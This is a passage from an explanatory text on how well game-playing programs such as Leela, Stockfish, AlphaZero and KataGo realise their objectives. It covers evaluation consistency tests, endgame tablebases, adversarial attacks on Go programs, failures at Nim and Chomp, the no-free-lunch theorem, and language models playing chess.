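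### Comparing evaluations with one another

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela's evaluations with four rules.

The most general rule is position mirroring, the colour swap described earlier. The forced-move rule applies when a player has only one legal move, since playing it cannot change the expected result. The recommended-move rule extends this to the engine's own choice. If the engine rates a position by its best move, playing that move should leave the rating roughly unchanged. Board transformations apply only when there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Nothing in such a position depends on the direction of the board, so rotating or reflecting it should not change the rating.

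For the first three rules, the researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for board transformations they generated 200,000 at random, giving each side the same four pieces. For each of these positions, they recorded the largest change in Leela's evaluation over seven rotations and reflections. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation and returned a number from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The table shows how often its evaluation changed by more than a given amount.

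| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

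Small disagreements were common, but the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 under rotation or reflection in only about 180 of the 200,000 positions. Equivalent positions have the same true value, so in each of these cases at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong by more than 0.25. The rate for mirroring is probably low because AlphaZero-style networks take in the board from the side of the player to move.

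Some inconsistent evaluations led to bad moves, though not all do. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

More search reduced failures in the recommended-move test, though with diminishing returns. With only one position evaluated, and so no real search, 53.9 per cent of the tests showed a change of more than 0.05. The figure was 19.5 per cent at 400 positions and 6.5 per cent at 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 positions cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

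Random testing also understates how bad the failures can be. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined positions to make Leela's evaluations change as much as possible when the board was rotated 180 degrees. When Leela searched 1,600 positions per evaluation, the algorithm found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

They then tested Stockfish 15.1, adjusted to Leela's strength. Its scores can't be compared directly with Leela's, because it gives a 100 per cent chance of winning much more readily, but its two evaluation functions can be compared with each other. When the board was transformed, Stockfish's score changed by more than 0.5 in 1.8 per cent of positions with its neural network and 0.4 per cent with its older hand-written function. But the search covered about fifty times as many positions with the older function.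 When that search was cut to the same size as the neural version's, the older function's rate rose to 6.9 per cent. The researchers regard this as slight evidence that search contributes more to consistency than a good evaluation function does.

Two programs of equal strength can therefore differ in consistency, and a very strong program can contradict itself. Bounded optimality helps explain why designers might tolerate this. An engine could give all eight rotations and reflections of a pawnless board the same value by evaluating each one and averaging the results. But each of those evaluations would then take eight times as long, and the errors this corrects are mostly tiny and in positions that rarely occur. Under a chess clock, the lost time could easily make the engine play worse overall.

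### Comparing moves with exact answers

Near the end of a game, endgame tablebases give researchers a better test of moves than checking for agreement. They list the result of every position with a small number of pieces, counting the kings. Anderson and colleagues explain that tablebase makers work backwards from finished games, as Böck did for Connect Four. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, published on the chess site Lichess, revoof announced the first free tablebase for seven pieces. Anyone can use these tables to mark a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

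Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela's moves for mistakes in three- and four-piece endings, using only positions where a mistake was possible. They compared a strong network with a weak one that had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play, each with and without search. These are the combined figures for their six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions.

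| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with a search of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Training and search each removed most of the mistakes, and with both, mistakes remained in about one in 29,000 positions. In the three-piece endings, the strong network with search made none. Haque and colleagues give no figure for random moves, so the weak network is the closest available baseline. It probably makes fewer mistakes than random play would, since even 60 training updates improve a network somewhat.

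Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position with a pawn on each side, the strong network without search chose the winning pawn move. With searches of up to 1,600 steps, Leela switched to a king move that only drew, because the network overrated the resulting position. From 2,700 steps onwards, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela returned to the pawn move. This is a local version of Nau's pathology, although Leela's search averages its evaluations instead of taking maximums and minimums. Haque and colleagues found that deeper search eventually corrected such errors in the endings they examined. Deeper search does not always correct them within a practical limit. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a chess position in which Leela's network favoured the wrong move and the engine missed the winning sequence after exploring more than a million positions.

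Sadmine and colleagues extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to a sample of five-piece endings, with both engines set to a rating of 2850. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 per cent for Leela. Some of Stockfish's errors were ones a club player should avoid. When White had a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87 per cent of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was already attacking the pawn.

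Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tested it, and Leela still made fewer. But 400 positions is a normal amount of work for Leela, while Stockfish searches that many in a tiny fraction of a second, and its small network makes sense only as part of a much larger search. The test shows what the two evaluation functions have learned about endings, but it gives little evidence of which engine would play them better in a real game.

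Even the combined error rates probably overstate how often engines err in endings in practice, because an engine can look up the answer in a tablebase, as Deep Blue did. Tablebases don't cover the middlegame, so researchers can show that an engine's evaluations there are inconsistent, or that a stronger engine chooses a different move, but they can't say what share of its moves are mistakes.

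## Go: learned judgement that can still be beaten

Go programs have no tablebases for the full-sized board, and nobody knows what result optimal play would give. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible states at about 10¹⁷². Work on exact solutions, such as *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), is still limited to small boards.

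Shannon's way of scoring a position also works poorly in Go. All stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may take dozens of moves to settle. AlphaZero avoids this problem by learning its evaluation function from games against itself. Its training rewards only the result of the game, so it has the right objective. Any failure must therefore come from its estimates or from how it uses them to choose moves.

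### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The program starts from a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes it as $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. For a position $s$, the network gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a number $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates the result.

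AlphaZero then refines this first guess with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average value of every move on the path. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

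$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum counts all the simulations that have continued from $s$, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. $Q$ favours moves that have done well, while the other term favours moves that have a high network probability but have been tried in few simulations. That term shrinks each time the move is tried. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

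Suppose there are three moves, $c$ is 1, and 16 simulations have continued from the current position. The square root is then 4.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position that the network rates at −0.9, B's average falls to (5 × 0.30 − 0.9)/6 = 0.10 and its total to about 0.28. A's total is still about 0.32, so the simulation after that tries A.

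In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. One mistaken evaluation can give a barely tried move a high average, but the search keeps visiting a move only if its average stays high. In training games, AlphaZero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which makes the games more varied.

### From random play to strong play

Training begins with random weights. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations per move, and records each position together with the search's share of visits for each move, $\pi_a$, and the eventual result, $z$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

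$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the middle part penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last part keeps the weights small. If the search in the example ends with 240 visits for A, 520 for B and 40 for C, training moves the network's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. Later searches will start from a better guess in similar positions.

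Play in the earliest games is nearly random, but the rules still give each game a correct result. Even at this level, a player who is far ahead near the end usually wins, so the network can first learn to recognise positions that are nearly decided. The search can then aim for those positions, which improves play near the end of the next games and makes their results a better guide to slightly earlier positions. Good judgement spreads backwards from the end, much as the labels did in Connect Four, except that AlphaZero learns from a sample that leaves out most positions. For Go, the training took 21 million games and 34 hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

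*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) classes this loop as a special case of generalised policy improvement. The theorem behind it concerns an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected result of following $\pi$ from position $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ the expected result of playing $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The policy improvement theorem states that

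$$\text{if}\quad \sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{ for every } s,\quad\text{then}\quad V^{\pi'}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{ for every } s.$$

The condition means that using $\pi'$ for one move and then returning to $\pi$ never does harm. Using $\pi'$ for two moves does no harm either, because the condition also holds wherever the first move leads. Repeating this argument to the end of the game shows that following $\pi'$ throughout never does harm.

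The theorem assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed, but in self-play both sides change. It therefore guarantees that the new version does at least as well against the old version as the old version did against itself, but it doesn't guarantee improvement against other opponents. If the values were exact, self-play would still reach optimal play in a finite game without chance, because each round would correct the moves one step further from the end of the game, as backward induction does.

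AlphaZero doesn't have exact values, so it loses the guarantee. Its search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes. Even close estimates can lead to a slightly worse choice than the old policy's, by the bound in the chess section. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes another difficulty: each simulation's moves depend on the results of earlier ones, so the averages in the tree do not come from one fixed way of playing. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a simplified version of the method converges if the search looks far enough ahead. The theorem's condition must also hold at every position, but training only corrects the network on positions that arise in its games.

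AlphaZero became very strong despite all this. In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported three matches of 100 games each, with one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

In 2018, *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, which reported a longer chess match. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

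In the 2017 chess match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero benefited from averaging its evaluations, because a network's errors tend to cancel out over a large tree, whereas Stockfish's minimax search passes the largest errors up to the current position. Averaging works if the errors are largely independent. In Go, if every position in the tree contains the same misjudged group of stones, averaging does not remove the error.

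### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues found such an error in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by an improved version of AlphaZero's method. The researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker began with random weights, played only against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search was like AlphaZero's, except that on KataGo's turns it took the move from KataGo's network. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights. A random player would lose nearly every game against the full KataGo, so they started the attacker against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, they matched it against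 a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained with, a computer then counts the board as it stands. Human players would first agree to remove stones that have no chance of surviving. KataGo, playing without search, passed while such stones still reduced its score, and the attacker then passed too and won. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

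Training against this protected version produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker searched 600 positions per move in all these games.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | KataGo's passing | Attacker's wins | Games |
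|---|---|---|---|
| None | restricted | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | restricted | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | normal | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | normal | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | normal | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the attacker still won most games at that level. The test had only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 84 per cent.

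Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. KataGo beats the amateurs, so this is a real case of the circular results that Schmid warned about. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

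Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the method against several more. ELF OpenGo was already known to have a different weakness. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), it often mishandled ladders, a pattern of repeated threats that beginners learn.

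Idealised forms of self-play converge to a policy that nobody can exploit, but ordinary self-play can leave even a simple error like this in place because both sides use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither side has much reason to attack one, so the error rarely causes a loss and training rarely corrects it. Search also does little to correct the error, because it averages evaluations from the same network, and these all rate the ring as safe until a simulation reaches the capture itself.

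### Training against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. Within months, the original attacker could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against one that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. A new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, it won 27 per cent, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research institute FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker won 56 per cent of games against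 the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about a thousandth of that search.

They also found a new kind of attack, which beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when it searched 512 positions per move. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier board position. This is odd, because KataGo trained with that rule and its network's input includes the forbidden moves. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

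A more thorough defence alternated attack and repair over nine rounds. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18 per cent of its training games, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a little search, the final version beat all the earlier attackers in most games. But the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, despite using about a quarter as much computing power in training. An attacker trained from a different starting point won 81 per cent when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

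KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its judgement from small patches of the board, might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe. Such a rule could fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the top humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move, but an attacker won 78 per cent of games against it even when the program searched twice as many. They concluded that convolution was not the cause. They suspect self-play training, but they did not test a strong program trained in another way.

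Tseng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in April 2025. Other recent work looks for easier ways to find or check such errors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a program blunders. The method doesn't require training an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems* analyses 83 full-board problems in which exact solvers settled whether a group could survive. Such solvers can show whether a program's judgement is right in part of a Go position, as tablebases do in chess endgames.

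### Unsound everywhere, or sound on familiar ground?

One reading of these results is that KataGo never properly learned what its objective requires. Winning at Go depends on which groups survive, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise. The rival reading is that KataGo is close to rational on positions like those it trained on and unreliable elsewhere, as expected of a program that learned from a sample. This fits its victories over professionals and its success against any fixed attack once it has trained on examples.

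A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* restates the disagreement as two possibilities that researchers can test. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker can always find another. After the nine rounds of repair, the last attacker still won by capturing rings, which is evidence against the first possibility. But the repaired networks were harder to beat at high levels of search, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks take too much computation to find.

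KataGo does seem near-rational on familiar positions, but this claim is weaker than it sounds, because human judgements of similarity are a poor guide to where a network is reliable. Networks that had trained on the rings from earlier attacks still misjudged the rings in later ones, which to a person pose much the same problem. Nim is harder to explain in terms of unfamiliar positions, because the same method fails there even without an attacker seeking them out.

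A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the failure well either. Stockfish's shortcuts save time in ordinary positions, but KataGo doesn't seem to gain anything by misjudging rings. Amateurs can judge them without much calculation, and KataGo often fails even after searching ten million positions. A program of the same size and speed could probably judge them correctly and play about as well otherwise. If so, KataGo is not bounded-optimal for any task where some opponents are attackers.

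How much the flaw matters depends on who those opponents are. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9 per cent of games against ordinary players and 3 per cent against the attacker. If one opponent in a thousand is the attacker, KataGo still wins 99.8 per cent overall, so the flaw barely changes its average result. If every opponent knows the attacker's method, its win rate falls to 3 per cent.

Exploitability, which measures a player's average loss to the opponent that does best against it, has the opposite defect. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. One attacker wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. A program that always resigns has an exploitability of 1, which is almost the same, as in Schmid's chess example.

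Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a program's robustness by whether it makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing power an attacker needs for training, and how far extra search during the game overcomes the weakness. Anyone can beat the program that resigns, while training the ring attacker took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Repeating the ring attack now takes far less effort, because a strong player can learn it from the published games.

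## Nim and Chomp: the right objective and play close to guessing

AlphaZero's method plays larger versions of Nim hardly better than chance, even though every game ends with a correct result and the program trains only to win. Nim has much simpler rules than Go, and a person can solve any position with pencil and paper.

### Winning Nim with binary sums

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians call Nim an impartial game because both players have the same moves in any position, unlike in chess, where White cannot move Black's pieces.

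To find out who is winning, write each heap's size in binary and add up the columns without carrying. A column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the nim-sum. Here it is for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010, or 2. Whenever the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here that means changing only the twos digit of one heap. Cutting the heap of 3 to 1 does this. The heaps of 4 and 5 would have to grow to 6 and 7, which the rules forbid. Only one of the 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 legal moves wins, so a random mover finds it one time in twelve.

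The rule works because a player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can keep doing so. The opponent must change one heap, which changes at least one column, so the nim-sum is no longer zero. The player then finds the leftmost column that gives 1, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips each of the heap's digits where the nim-sum has a 1, which makes the nim-sum zero again. The leftmost of these digits goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty table has a nim-sum of zero, which the opponent can never leave, so this player eventually takes the last counter.

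### Adding heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 counters and so on, and the program's search ran 50 to 100 simulations per move. They could use the nim-sum to check exactly both of the network's outputs, the suggested moves and the estimated result.

The network's top-ranked move was correct much more often than a random move on five heaps, but almost no more often on seven. The next table shows how often the network correctly predicted whether the player to move could win. The third column gives the share of all positions that the player to move can win, calculated from the nim-sum rule.

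| Heaps | Possible positions | Winning positions | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90.0% | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | about 50% |

A program that called every position a win would match the network's 90 per cent for five heaps. On the larger boards, the researchers tested 10,000 random positions. If each position was equally likely to be drawn, the network did far worse than such a program would. But calling every position a win doesn't help a player choose a move, so the accuracy of the network's suggested moves is better evidence of what it had learned.

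Individual positions show how the search can also fail. At the start of the five-heap game, the only winning move takes the whole heap of nine, and the network gave it a probability of 97.9 per cent. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine, but the network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The search still missed the winning move after more than four million simulations, although the whole game has only 3,840 positions. The reported percentages imply that the search tried this move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in total. The network's evaluation of the resulting position was probably wrong, so the search rarely returned to the move.

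On seven heaps, three of the 49 opening moves win. The network gave all the moves similar probabilities and rated the resulting positions as roughly even. After four million simulations, one winning move had received 1.15 per cent of the search's visits and another 0.65 per cent. An equal split would have given each move 2.04 per cent. The paper misidentifies the third winning move, which takes three counters from the heap of nine, not seven.

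The program did improve during training by another measure, its rating against its own earlier versions, although on seven heaps this rating levelled off after about 420 rounds. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A program that has memorised the right first move, taking both counters from the heap of two, will win every time it starts, because each later move can only remove one heap. It could be a champion at this game having learned nothing about most other positions.

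### Why parity is hard to learn

Once the heap of two is gone, the winner depends only on whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even (its parity). If one of the hundred places is covered, and its heap is equally likely to be there or gone, the other 99 places give no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Larger heaps cause the same difficulty, because the nim-sum is a parity test on each binary column.

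Neural networks usually learn from partial clues. An extra rook helps in most chess positions, so a network can learn its value early and learn the exceptions later. Parity provides no such clues, so a network that takes account of only 99 of the 100 places still does no better than guessing.

Training by self-play adds another problem. In early games the players make many mistakes, so training often labels a winning position as a loss. Many of these errors average out when partial clues exist. But Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's parity predictions to guesswork. More heaps also make games longer, which leaves more chances for a mistake. Random games last about 10 moves with five heaps and 16 with seven.

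They ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for each five-heap position. The table's suggested moves were about 80 per cent accurate, roughly twice the network's figure. Self-play therefore produced useful information even on this board, but the network failed to generalise from it.

In the other game, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best policy was to take one counter at a time to get as many turns as possible. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. That fits the parity explanation, but almost any learner would find such a simple policy. A game with a complicated solution that does not involve parity would have been a better test.

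Leela, the AlphaZero-style chess engine, has a milder form of the same weakness. In a chess position designed to imitate a small Nim game, its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning move 20.7 per cent. Its search corrected the choice after examining only a few positions.

These results don't prove that AlphaZero's method cannot learn Nim, because Zhou and Riis tried only a few designs. Their network processed the heaps in sequence, although the order of the heaps makes no difference in Nim. They suggest that a network designed to ignore the order might learn better.

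### Chomp and Connect Four with a solver's help

Chomp is another impartial game, played on a rectangular grid with a poisoned square in the top left corner. On each turn, a player chooses a square and removes it, along with every other remaining square in the rectangle that runs from it to the grid's bottom right corner. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses.

A result called the Sprague–Grundy theorem says that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number,

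$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\},$$

where mex means the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from the set. A player wins by moving to a position with a Grundy number of 0.

On a two-by-two board, the poisoned square alone has a Grundy number of 0, since the only move left loses. If one neighbour also remains, the only safe move leads to that position, so the number is 1. If both neighbours remain but the diagonal square is gone, every safe move leads to a position with the number 1, so the number is 0. The first player should therefore take the diagonal square.

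The same move wins on larger square boards. It leaves one row and one column of equal length, so the first player can copy each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Other rectangles lack this symmetry, but an argument like the one for tic-tac-toe shows that the first player can still always win. If taking the far corner does not win, the opponent has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. However, a player can't tell from this argument which first move wins.

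*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Chomp and Connect Four. One version learned only from self-play. For the other version, an exact solver marked the best moves in the training positions, and an extra term in the training loss penalised the network for giving those moves low probabilities. Neither version used the solver during search or play. Each version played 60 full games against itself and was also tested on a small set of random positions.

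| Game | Training | Error-free games | Moves matching solver | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
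| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The plain program made no mistakes in its sample games on square Chomp boards, where copying works. On the two rectangles in the table, its first move was wrong in every game. The smaller board has two winning openings among its 90 squares, and the larger has one among its 110, so random players would probably have found only one or two winning openings in all 120 games. The program's openings were therefore no better than guesses. Its later moves matched the solver more often, but random moves also become more likely to be right as the board shrinks, and Kong and colleagues give no figure for them.

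The Connect Four figures count a slower win or a faster loss as an error, whereas in Chomp any move that kept the win counted as correct. In one sample Connect Four game by the plain program, the solver marked eight of the 39 moves as wrong. Three changed only how soon the game would end, while the other five turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. One of these five was the opening move, which gave up the first player's forced win. So the 78.5 per cent overstates how often the program made mistakes that changed the outcome, but its play was still far from perfect.

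Solver labels helped in both games. The perfect record on the larger Chomp board shows that the network could choose the right moves, although self-play had not taught it to. It still made mistakes in random positions on that board, so it was a champion there but not an expert. Kong and colleagues also tried showing the plain program the last three positions instead of one, an idea Riis had proposed for Nim. This did not help in Chomp, where a single move can change the shape of the whole board.

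Kong and colleagues also found that self-play results were often misleading. In the plain program's Connect Four games, players went on to win from 14.4 per cent of the positions that were lost for them according to the solver, and training treats these positions as wins.

The experiments were small. The Chomp programs trained on 7,000 games and the Connect Four programs on 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million for Go. Each result comes from three training runs. More training might well remove many of the Connect Four errors.

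### No search method is best for every objective

The Nim results raise the question of whether a better learning method could do well at everything. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers methods that try options one at a time and use the values found so far to choose the next. Averaged over all possible objective functions, no such method beats random search.

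Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or containing a prize. There are eight possible arrangements, and each is a different objective function. A player opens two boxes and succeeds by finding at least one prize. If all eight are equally likely, the player has a six in eight chance of success whichever two boxes they open. Looking in the first box before choosing the second doesn't help, because if the first is empty, each of the others contains a prize in half of the remaining arrangements.

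Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to match, so that the middle box never differs from both of the others. This rules out two arrangements and leaves six.

| Boxes opened | Success in all eight arrangements | Success in the remaining six |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 75% | 67% |
| Middle and right | 75% | 67% |
| Left and right | 75% | 83% |
| Random pair | 75% | 72% |

Opening the two end boxes now beats random choice because it uses a pattern. A player who opens neighbouring boxes does worse than random choice, despite wanting the prize just as much.

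The general theorem says that for any two search methods $A$ and $B$,

$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,A)=\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,B).$$

Here $f$ runs over all objective functions on a finite set of options, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the values found in the first $m$ tries, with no option tried twice. Any measure of success that depends only on these values therefore has the same average for both methods.

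The standard reply is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. When there are many options, almost all of those functions have no pattern, so the values already seen don't help predict the rest. Chess is different because similar positions often have similar values.

This reply is convincing, but it means the theorem does not explain the failure at Nim. Nim has a very simple pattern, and a program that computes nim-sums wins every position that can be won. The AlphaZero-style network failed because it does not easily learn that kind of pattern. The theorem does explain why no method can be good at finding every kind of pattern. A narrow system can beat random choice only if its design or training suits the patterns in its task.

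### Language models told to win at chess

A general language model is a useful comparison because its designers did not build it for chess. A user can tell it to win, but to do so it must also be able to play well and give its moves in a form that the chess program accepts.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves before choosing. A model lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction, and a game that reached 100 moves was a draw. Most models did not consistently beat the random opponent. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won more games than they lost.

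| Models | Won | Drawn | Lost through invalid instructions | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 0% |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% | 2.8% |

Most losses therefore came from failing to give a valid instruction rather than from being outplayed. GPT-4o, which had beaten a random player in up to 92 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, won 3.3 per cent of its chess games and drew 90 per cent. It could usually finish a game but hardly ever force checkmate. OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, won every game.

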